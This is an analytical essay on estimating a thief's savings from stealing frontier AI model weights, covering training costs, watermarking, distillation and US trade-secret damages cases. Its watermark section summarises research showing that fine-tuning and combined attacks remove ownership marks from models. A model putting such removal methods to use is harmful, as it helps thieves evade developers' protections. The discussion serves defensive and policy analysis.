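# Estimating what a thief saves by stealing frontier model weights

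## What a thief of model weights gets, and why a watermark is measured against it

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model, so a thief who copies the weights has copied the model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review of the science, and a thief who takes the finished weights avoids a large part of that cost. An estimate of this saving shows how much it must cost to remove a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership in the weights, for the watermark to make theft unprofitable. Developers need the estimate to choose a watermark, insurers to price the loss of a model, courts to assess damages, and policymakers to decide how much protection to require.

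### From data to a file of numbers

Current AI models pass information through layers of small processing units loosely inspired by neurons. A weight is the strength of one connection between these units, and a large model has billions of weights. They start at arbitrary values. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm measures the model's mistakes and adjusts the weights so that the next mistakes are smaller. After enough rounds, the weights encode whatever the model can do.

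The work behind a frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the best of its time, affects the weights at different stages. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, filter out duplicates and harmful items, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. None of this changes the weights yet. The developer also runs experiments, many of them smaller training runs that test a mixture of data, a training setting or an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) before the main run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages but does not list experiments as one of them, so they are easy to forget when adding up what a model cost. An experiment produces weights too, but the developer usually throws them away and keeps the decision that the experiment informed.

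Pre-training is the long run in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. The base model's weights reflect the data, the settings that did best in earlier experiments, and the computation of the run itself. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts towards what scored well. The same report finds that since January 2025, gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

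What a thief gets depends on which file they take. A base model stolen before post-training holds much less of the developer's spending than the released version does. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, notes that thieves can also take a model that its developer has trained but not yet deployed. After post-training, the developer adds things that are not part of the weights, such as content filters, web search and a chat interface. ChatGPT is a system built in this way around models like GPT-5. A thief who takes only the weights would have to do without these additions or build substitutes.

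Theft matters only when a developer keeps its weights private and gives customers access to the model through its own or a partner's servers. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can then run and alter the model on their own hardware, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in its study of how to secure weights, names two other requirements. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, a much smaller secret that many employees have to know and that a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. *Certified Safe* calls having the weights functionally equivalent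 to having trained the model. That seems about right for running the stolen model, but it overstates how much the weights help a thief build the next one, because the file contains no training data, training code or record of what the developer tried and gave up. Such know-how can leak separately. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

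Past cases give an estimator almost no data. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Few cases of malicious actors stealing weights have come to light since, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report of autumn 2026 on a US congressman who had asked five AI companies for data on every known attempt. An estimator therefore has to work out the thief's saving from what honest developers pay.

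### Copied answers and misused accounts

Most of the events that news headlines call model theft are distillation, in which someone puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. For example, Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports on an advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers the same accusation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that a bill in Congress against such query-and-copy methods is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

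Distillation also saves money, but a different amount from stealing the weights, because the distiller gets only the teacher's answers and still has to supply a student model and pay to train it. Distillation alone also can't produce a model better than the best existing one, since it needs a teacher. A watermark in the teacher's weights does not carry over to the answers unless its designer built it to show up in them. Technical papers add to the confusion between distillation and weight theft. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) uses "model stealing" to mean extraction through queries, and much of the research on watermarks follows that usage.

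Stealing access is different again, because the thief gets no copy of the model. Someone with a hijacked login, a fraudulent account or resold access can use the model on the owner's terms and machines until the owner notices and closes the account. They avoid a customer's bill or a customer's restrictions. News reports tend to confuse this with distillation because distillers need accounts. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports a claim by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that three Chinese firms created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through them. If the claim is correct, those firms misused accounts to distil a model but did not obtain Claude's weights, so the saving from stolen weights would be the wrong measure of what they gained.

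### What a watermark in the weights does

A watermark lets a model's owner prove that another model is a copy. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of marks in image-classifying models, describes a watermark as two procedures. The first takes a model, a secret key and a message (a string of bits) and returns a marked model. The second takes the key and any suspect model and returns a message. If the share of bits that match the original message exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the owner declares the suspect a copy. Independently trained models must fall below the threshold for the test to prove copying.

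To check a suspect model for the watermark, the owner can read its weights directly (a white-box test) or send it inputs and study its outputs (a black-box test). If the thief sells access online, the owner will probably be limited to a black-box test. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes an early black-box design in which the owner trains the model to give odd, prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs. A suspect model that gives the same answers is almost certainly a copy.

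*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that works with both tests. A language model's last layer can have a bias for each token, a number that makes the token more or less likely to appear. The owner draws a small random number for every token from a normal distribution with spread ε, adds it to the bias, and keeps the list of random numbers, Δ, as the key. To test a suspect's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases x from the suspect's biases c and computes the inner product (c − x)·Δ. For an untouched copy, c − x equals Δ, so the score is the sum of the squared random numbers, about nε² for a vocabulary of n tokens. For an independently trained model, the differences are unrelated to the key, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel and the score stays comparatively close to zero. If the owner has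 only text, adding up the key's numbers for the distinct tokens in it approximates the same score. In the experiments, about 300 tokens were enough.

For this purpose, the watermark has to be in the weights. A company that serves a closed model can also watermark its text by biasing the model's word choices during generation, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without that step, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) illustrates.

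A watermark does not stop a thief from copying a model or using the copy. Lederer and colleagues call ownership checks a weak form of protection because the owner must first suspect a particular model, then get some access to it, and generally bear the burden of proof. *iSeal* (2025) notes that a thief with full control of a stolen model can alter its replies to evade a test that looks for exact answers. Lukas and colleagues nevertheless regard detection as a powerful deterrent. It may well be one for a company that wants to sell the model openly, but an intelligence service that runs the model in a sealed building has much less reason to fear detection.

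### Why the standard is economic

A thief can easily remove a watermark if they don't mind ruining the model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* gives the extreme example of setting every weight to zero. Removal therefore counts only if the watermark becomes undetectable while the model stays useful. An ideal watermark would make this impossible.

Theory rules out a watermark that no thief can remove. Christ and colleagues prove their mark unremovable only under assumptions about what the thief knows. They need those assumptions because a thief who knows enough to train a good model can ignore the stolen one and train an unmarked one. They also cite an earlier proof that a sufficiently strong adversary can remove any watermark from a language model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) builds the same limit into its definition of a watermark for classification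 tasks. The owner sends test questions to a suspect. Someone with as much computation as the owner must be able to answer them well, since an honest rival who trained a separate model has to pass. The definition can therefore require a thief to fail only if the thief has less computation than the owner. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) offers a different kind of guarantee, which covers only changes to the weights within a set distance.

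Watermarks have done worse in experiments than the proofs suggest. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes for image models that were claimed to be robust and found that none withstood every attack. No single published attack removed all the marks, but combinations of attacks did, and the models kept high accuracy. Results for language models are more mixed. Christ and colleagues found that their strongest attack cut the detection rate to 50% only after text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100. But their proof for marks in text assumes that the thief changes only the last-layer biases, and *OpenMarkX* objects that many open models have no such biases, so an added set is easy to find and delete. In *DNF* (2026), two short rounds of ordinary fine-tuning removed one earlier mark entirely and left another intact. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that further training weakened every method on one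 of its tests, and *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) claims that its own mark survives fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models. A user with little money to spend might make many of these changes to a model anyway. A thief prepared to spend millions on removal would be harder to stop, and small academic experiments provide little evidence of what that thief could do.

If some thief can always remove the mark, a watermark should be judged by how much removal costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that stealing a model saves a thief the $500 million it would cost to develop one honestly. If removal costs $50,000, the thief keeps almost all of that saving. If it costs $250 million, the thief keeps half. If it costs $500 million, the thief saves nothing by stealing. No watermark can push the cost much higher for a thief capable of building a model, because they could build an unmarked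 one for that amount instead.

Lukas and colleagues came close to this standard when they called a removal attack efficient if it needs few resources compared with retraining from scratch. But the cost of retraining understates what a thief saves, because the thief also avoids paying for data, experiments and staff. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* quotes an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It adds that this figure covers only the chips, and that data and engineers may have cost more.

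The amount saved also depends on the thief. Lederer and colleagues list the usual reasons for taking a model as a lack of data, expertise, time or computing power, or unwillingness to accept the owner's terms and fees. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that an attacker with enough data to train a good model has less reason to steal one. A rival laboratory with its own chips and researchers would save far less by stealing the same file than a newcomer who has neither. The cost of removing a watermark therefore has to be compared with what that particular thief would otherwise have spent on an equally useful model, minus what they still spend with the stolen one.

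## Choosing which saving to estimate

A published figure for what the developer spent is easy to find, but even an accurate one can be far from what the thief saved by stealing the weights.

### Historical, reproduction and replacement cost

People quote at least three different amounts as the cost of a model. Its historical cost is what the developer spent on it, including on dead ends. Its reproduction cost is what it would cost to build the same model again with the same recipe at today's prices. Its replacement cost is what a particular thief would have to pay today for a model equally useful to them.

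These costs can differ widely, as the following invented figures show. Suppose a developer spent $300 million on a model two years ago (the historical cost), more than half of it on experiments. Chips have become cheaper since then, and the developer knows exactly what worked, so it could repeat the successful run for $80 million (the reproduction cost). A competitor without the recipe might need $60 million for a run with newer methods and $50 million for the experiments to get that run right, so its replacement cost would be $110 million.

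An estimate of the saving has to start from replacement cost, which is what the thief would spend on the next best way of getting an equally useful model. Stealing pays only if it is cheaper than that. The replacement can be a different model, and what the developer originally spent doesn't matter. The estimate also needs a date, because the same weights save a thief less as methods improve and chips get cheaper.

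Historical and reproduction cost are still worth knowing because they are easier to find than the thief's saving and, under some conditions, set bounds on it. Historical cost is a ceiling (before adding anything for time saved) if the thief would have worked at least as efficiently as the developer and paid no more for chips and people. An inexperienced thief may not meet that condition, nor does one who would have paid a premium for smuggled chips. Reproduction cost is a floor if the thief lacks the recipe and the model is recent. The floor can fail after a year or two, because better methods may make an equally useful model cost less than a rerun of the old one. It also fails if the thief already has a comparable model or could get one cheaply.

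### The formula

The replacement cost has several parts, and it helps to write them out:

> Saving = final run + (repeat share × experiments) + (repeat share × data, staff and other costs) + value of time − costs the thief still bears

The total has a cap, which is the cost of the cheapest alternative, lawful or unlawful, that would have served the thief as well.

The final-run term is what this thief would have paid for the computation that produced the released weights, including both pre-training and post-training. It isn't multiplied by a repeat share because producing a new set of weights always requires a training run. The term is zero for a thief who has already trained an equally good model.

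Experiments are the other training runs behind the model, from small tests and failed attempts to larger runs that the developer never released. Data, staff and other costs cover only the part of the developer's non-computing spending that went into this model, such as licences, expert labour and salaries.

The repeat share is the fraction of that past spending the thief would have had to repeat. It is usually below one, partly because some of what the developer paid to learn has since become public through papers and open models, and partly because the thief may already know some of the rest. If the developer spent $100 million on experiments and the thief could have skipped $70 million of them, the repeat share is 0.3. The share can differ between experiments, data and staff, since a laboratory can have plenty of researchers and still lack licensed books. It could exceed one for a group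 so inexperienced that it would waste more than the developer did.

An estimator has to judge the repeat share, because it depends on events that never happened. A careless guess can make the estimate of the saving badly wrong, even if the experiments were costed carefully. The estimator should give a range and say what the thief already knows and owns at each end of it.

The value of time is how much more a model is worth to the thief now than after the months it would take to build one. Any extra profit from an early start belongs only in this term.

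The thief still pays any costs that the theft creates or doesn't remove. For example, engineers have to get an unfamiliar model working and replace the missing filters and tools. The cost of running the model mostly cancels out, because the thief would have had to run a home-built model too.

The cap matters because the first four terms assume that the thief would otherwise have built a model. Many thieves would have done something cheaper, such as downloading an open-weight model, paying for access or distilling someone else's system. If one of these would have served as well, its cost replaces the first four terms. The saving is then that cost minus the thief's remaining costs, or zero if the result is negative.

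The estimate counts unlawful alternatives because its purpose is to predict whether stealing the weights is worth the trouble. Someone who could have done the same work through hijacked accounts does not save the cost of a laboratory by taking the weights. A court case may be different, since a judge might well refuse to hear a defendant argue that another crime would have been cheaper.

### Who the thief is

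For most estimates, it is enough to distinguish a group with no AI laboratory, a capable follower and a rival at the frontier.

A group with no AI laboratory, such as a criminal gang, a start-up with money but no researchers, or a government without an AI industry, would hardly ever have built the model itself, so the cost of building it usually overstates what the group saves by stealing. That cost is higher than for any other kind of thief, because the group has no training cluster, data or experience, and its repeat shares are close to one or above. A gang that wants to write fraudulent messages in twenty languages could use an open-weight model instead, so the cap is low and the saving is small. If a group could never have raised the $500 million to build the model, its realistic alternative was to go without, and it saves at most what using the model is worth to it. The exception is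 a rich government that needs abilities no open or rentable model has, whose saving could exceed everything the developer spent.

A capable follower trains large models but is some months behind the best. Of the possible thieves, it probably saves the most money that it would otherwise have spent. It wants a frontier model to compete, so an older open model is no substitute, and it has the budget and staff to train one. The theft saves it the whole final training run. It has already done some of the experiments, so its repeat share is in the middle. The months it gains may be worth as much to it as the computing it saves.

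A rival at the frontier already has a model about as good as the stolen one, or will soon. Its final-run term is zero or close to it, and its repeat shares are low. The rival may still gain where the stolen model is stronger, say at writing software, and then the saving is roughly the cost of closing that gap.

A watermark that makes theft pointless for the rival could therefore be much too weak to deter the follower. Anyone estimating the saving has to decide which thief to deter before putting numbers into the formula.

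### Avoided development cost as damages

US courts face a similar problem when someone steals a company's research. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can claim its own losses plus any gain to the taker not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. One form of gain is avoided cost, which is close to replacement cost. Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) defines avoided cost as what the defendant would have spent to develop the secret independently.

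A jury may instead be shown what the owner spent. The leading example is *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. TriZetto makes Facets, a program that health insurers use to process claims. Syntel, a former subcontractor, used TriZetto's confidential software, tools and manuals to compete for work on customers' Facets systems. The trial judge told the jury that avoided costs were what Syntel would have spent to achieve the same result without the secrets. TriZetto's expert offered a historical cost of about $285 million, part of the more than $500 million that TriZetto had spent on Facets. The figure covered 2004 to 2014 and excluded research that clients had funded.

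Syntel offered no figure of its own. Its lawyer argued that Syntel sold services, not software, and that it could have used the same material for free under an access agreement with TriZetto. These arguments concern the repeat share and the cap in the formula. If they were right, Syntel saved only a small fraction of $285 million. The jury awarded the full $284,855,192, plus twice that amount in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced to the same amount as the original award.

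The appeals court vacated the $285 million in May 2023. It held that TriZetto could not recover avoided costs on these facts because it had suffered no compensable harm beyond $8.5 million in lost profits, not because the expert had measured the wrong cost. TriZetto still had its secrets and still earned money from them, and an injunction barred Syntel from using them again. The judges left room for avoided-cost awards in other cases, for instance if the taker uses the secret to develop a competing product, destroys its value for the owner, or remains able to profit from it. A theft of model weights would probably be such a case if the thief published them or ran them where no US injunction reaches.

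TriZetto later tried again to recover its development costs, asking for a royalty equal to half of them. The trial court refused because New York law ties damages to the owner's actual loss, according to Faegre Drinker's *Under New York law trade secret damages must reflect plaintiffs actual loss*. Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?* reports that a second damages trial ended in a $70 million judgment for lost profits. On 27 March 2026, the trial judge upheld nearly $70 million in compensation and amended the punitive damages to about $140 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cognizant’s Punitive Award in Trade Secrets Case Cut Again* (2026).

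Motorola had more success against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. After failing for years to build a comparable product, Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought thousands of technical documents and source code with them. Hytera then launched radios functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's. It looks much like a capable follower. The trial judge put Hytera's avoided research and development costs at $73.6 million, its profits from the stolen secrets between May 2016 and June 2019 at $135.8 million, and Motorola's lost profits at $86.2 million.

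The jury had awarded $209.4 million for the trade secrets, which combined Hytera's profits with the research costs it avoided. The judge removed the $73.6 million for avoided research as double counting, because Hytera's profits were already larger by what it hadn't spent on that research. Similarly, an estimator who adds the full cost of building a model to everything a thief earns from a stolen one counts part of the gain twice.

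In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, explained that Motorola could claim either Hytera's profits or its own lost profits plus the research costs Hytera avoided, whichever was larger. The second amount came to $159.8 million, but Motorola had not appealed over the difference, so the court affirmed the lower award of $135.8 million, along with $271.6 million in punitive damages. It sent the copyright damages and the question of a permanent injunction back to the trial court, which was still issuing opinions in August 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

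Hamilton also recorded that Hytera had presented fabricated evidence that inflated its research costs. Often only the thief knows what it had already achieved and what it would have done next, and it has a strong incentive to misrepresent both. Spending by comparable honest companies may be a better guide to the repeat share than the thief's account.

Appeals courts disagree about how much harm an owner must show. The Second Circuit declined to follow two earlier decisions that had upheld avoided-cost awards despite finding little or no loss to the owner. One award was $140 million against Tata Consultancy Services, largely for its head start over the software company Epic, although Tata's attempt to enter Epic's market had failed. The other was $8.8 million to the manufacturer PPG. Hamilton agreed with the Second Circuit that there must be harm beyond the owner's actual loss, but found such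 harm in Hytera's use of the secrets to develop its own product. Farella concludes that whether an owner can recover avoided costs may depend on where it sues.

This disagreement has little bearing on watermarks. Judges look for an injury because damages are meant to compensate the owner. Deterrence depends on what the thief gains, which can be a great deal even when the copy causes the owner no loss.

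### Loss in criminal sentencing

In criminal cases, the US sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for theft when the loss is larger. The official commentary lists the cost of developing a trade secret, along with any fall in the secret's value, among the factors a judge may use to estimate the loss, and the estimate only has to be reasonable. In practice, a sentence often depends on intended loss, the financial harm the defendant purposely sought to cause. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* reports that courts have found intended loss does not necessarily equal either the development cost or the gain the defendant hoped for.

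The two sides in a trade-secret case can disagree widely about the size of the loss. In *United States v. Xue*, a case about secrets stolen from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the judge described their loss figures as "wildly varying". In *United States of America v. Shan Shi*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about foam for offshore drilling, the defence put the loss at zero.

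The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer indicted in 2024, is closer to AI. Ding took files about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them, so the case concerns know-how rather than weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

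Prosecutors still asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). Ding's lawyers argued for a range of zero to six months, saying Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show he had intended any (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months, saying the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of what he had done (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

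Google's development costs almost certainly played no part in that range, because a loss of even a few million dollars would have pushed the recommended sentence into years. But Ding could still have gained from the theft without a large loss to Google. Whoever wrote one document from Zhisuan, the start-up he founded in China, expected to skip a good deal of work. The document claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

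### Common errors

A company's total spending is the easiest number to find, but it is usually far too high because it includes the cost of serving customers, selling subscriptions, and researching models unrelated to the stolen one. TriZetto's expert at least removed client-funded work and counted only some of the years. A headline that treats a developer's whole annual budget as the saving from one stolen model lacks even those adjustments.

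For most followers, the cost of the final training run alone understates the saving, because it leaves out the work the developer did to decide which run to do. People often quote this figure because outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. It would be about right for a follower that had finished every experiment, hired everyone it needed and was in no hurry. It can also be too high, because a rival with an equally good model would not have needed the run.

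A usable estimate also has to specify the thief, the date and what the thief would have done without the weights, because the saving differs between thieves. A single figure for what the weights are "worth", with no thief or date given, cannot be used to decide how much a watermark should cost to remove.

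## Costing the final training run

The first term in the formula for the saving is what the thief would have paid for the training run that produced the weights. Developers of closed models seldom publish this cost, so an outsider has to estimate it from the amount of computation in the run, the speed of the chips and the hourly price of a chip.

### From arithmetic to dollars

The usual measure of a training run is its number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Every chip has a peak speed in FLOP per second, but in training it falls well short of the peak because it often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that it really achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the standard conversion to dollars,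 which is easier to follow in two steps:

> Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)
>
> Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

The largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI knows of is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25e18 FLOP in an hour, so the run would take about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $0.8 billion. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need five and a half months.

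The peak speed has to match the run's number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. The 9.89e14 figure applies to BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers have used. Training in an 8-bit format, FP8, was only emerging in 2025 and might become standard by about 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513e15 for FP8, but only where the developer has said that it trained in that format, which seems a sensible default. With the FP8 peak, the same run would take about 262 million chip-hours and cost $0.5 billion if utilisation stayed at 35%.

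If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, an analyst can estimate the training FLOP with a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter (roughly, each weight) per token of data. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the estimate should include only the parameters used per token.

Estimates of a closed model's training FLOP usually come from multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation. Converting the result back into chip-hours with a different utilisation adds an avoidable error, since the original estimate of the hours was better. Epoch AI separately estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, well below the $0.8 billion calculated above. Together with 5e26 FLOP, those hours imply a utilisation of about 57%, which is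 unusually high. Training partly in FP8 might explain it, but the FLOP and the hours both rest on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague, so one of them may be wrong. The $0.8 billion therefore serves only to illustrate the method, and $490 million is the better estimate for Grok 4.

### How far the answer moves

The cost rises in proportion to the hourly price and falls as utilisation improves. For the run of 5e26 FLOP, plausible values of the two give the following results:

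| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 million | $1.05 billion | $1.40 billion | $2.11 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | $0.42 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.84 billion |

The highest cost is five times the lowest, though the run is the same.

Evidence on utilisation is limited. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50% in its notes on method. It had figures for only 22 models when it looked for a trend, and these showed a slight rise over time. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the pre-training runs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (and less for reinforcement learning). Their range is lower because they assume H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections to other chips.

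The saving depends on the utilisation that the thief would have achieved. A thief with H800s, or one that has never run a large cluster, might manage 20% where the developer managed 40%. At the same hourly price, the same run would then have cost the thief twice as much.

The corners of the table exaggerate the uncertainty, because utilisation and price are unlikely to take their worst values together. Denain and Wu account for this with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw values at random 50,000 times and look at the spread of the results. To apply the same approach here, suppose that the 10th and 90th percentiles are 20% and 50% for utilisation and $1.50 and $3 for price, and that both follow log-normal distributions (the logarithm of each has a bell curve) and vary independently. The median cost is then about $0.94 billion, with an 80%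 chance that the cost lies between $0.53 billion and $1.7 billion. That range still spans a factor of three, and it doesn't include uncertainty about the number of FLOP.

### The price of a chip-hour

Rental prices have changed a lot. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys cloud companies and their customers about the prices customers actually pay. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in late 2023, $1.90 to $2.10 at the end of 2024 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price then rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that cloud companies sold out of chips for short-term rental. Many people had expected prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

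Advertised prices are higher than contract prices. On 10 October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud business listed an H100 at $6.88 an hour on demand and $5.97 for capacity paid for in advance, while the smaller companies Lambda and Runpod listed it at $3.99. At $6.88, the run of 400 million chip-hours would cost $2.8 billion, but a buyer on that scale negotiates. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals run on private contracts of at least six months, and that AI laboratories sign for four or five years to get tens of thousands of chips at once. An estimator should use the contract price from when the thief would have built the model. About $2 an hour is reasonable for 2024, and $2.35 or somewhat more for the spring of 2026, when the example run would have cost over $0.9 billion.

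Even that may be too low for an outsider in a tight market. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. A thief who needed 100,000 of them for five months would probably have had to sign a contract for several years. The thief could have sublet the chips after the run, as some customers were doing with their clusters, but a group without other AI work might have recovered only part of the cost of the remaining time.

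The running example, OpenAI in 2024, is simple to cost because the company rented its chips. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI built that year, from its training cluster rather than from FLOP, because the evidence on the cluster was better. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give 86 million chip-hours and $130 million, and the high values give 396 million and $1.2 billion. The geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $400 million. Denain and Wu estimate that all the final runs behind OpenAI's releases of that period cost roughly $500 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total. Someone who stole only GPT-4.5 would have saved only its share of that.

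### Renting and owning

Other developers, such as Google and Meta, train on chips that their parent company owns (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), so there is no rental bill for the run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares three ways of costing a model.

Their preferred method charges the run with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. They assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips offer more speed for the money. A chip's value here includes its share of the servers and of the network that connects them. The hardware cost is then approximately:

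> Value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the value falls. If a chip with its share of the equipment is worth $40,000 when the run begins, the formula gives $1.47 an hour. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kilowatt-hours of electricity per chip-hour, which adds 10 to 25 cents at the power prices Epoch assumes. The run would therefore cost an owner roughly $1.60 to $1.70 per chip-hour.

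Cottier and colleagues' cloud method multiplies chip-hours by a historical rental price. It is much simpler than their other method, but its estimates were about twice as high on average. They think it overstates what frontier developers pay, since those developers own their chips or have private deals. For Grok 4, however, Epoch AI got $490 million with both methods, using a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues used publicly available prices from 2015 to 2023, and the difference between these and contract prices may explain much of the gap they found.

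The third method covers the whole development of a model. It scales up the computing cost to include experiments and adds staff costs, which made up 29–49% of the total. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models because it needs far more information. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, the final run cost $40 million in hardware and electricity, while hardware for the whole development cost $90 million. An estimator who uses a whole-development figure for the final run and then adds experiments counts the experiments twice.

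A thief who would have had to rent chips saves the rental price. A thief who owns chips does not save the depreciation that Cottier and colleagues count, because it comes from progress in hardware and occurs whether the chips train a model or sit idle. The owner instead saves the value of the other work that the theft frees the chips to do. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, avoiding the run of 400 million chip-hours saves only the electricity, perhaps $40 million to $100 million. If the owner could have rented them out, or needed them to serve customers, the saving is close to the market price. In a market as tight as that of early 2026, the rental price therefore seems about right for most owners too. A state laboratory with spare chips and no customers would be an exception.

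The purchase price of the hardware is almost never the right estimate of what a thief saves, because a thief who bought the chips would still have them after the training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cluster behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they charge to the run. The purchase price is more useful for judging whether a given thief could have built the model at all.

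### The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and published unusually detailed figures for its training. The run used 2,048 H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which put the cost of the run at $5.576 million. As heise online's *DeepSeek* notes, this was a hypothetical rent, not a bill the company had paid.

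The figure of 2.788 million chip-hours looks credible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to a comparison of published models in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.3e24 FLOP, and completing those in the stated hours requires a utilisation of about 33%, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, but it put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed much cheaper computing. Outsiders can thus check the hours fairly well, but the dollar figure depends on the assumed price of computing.

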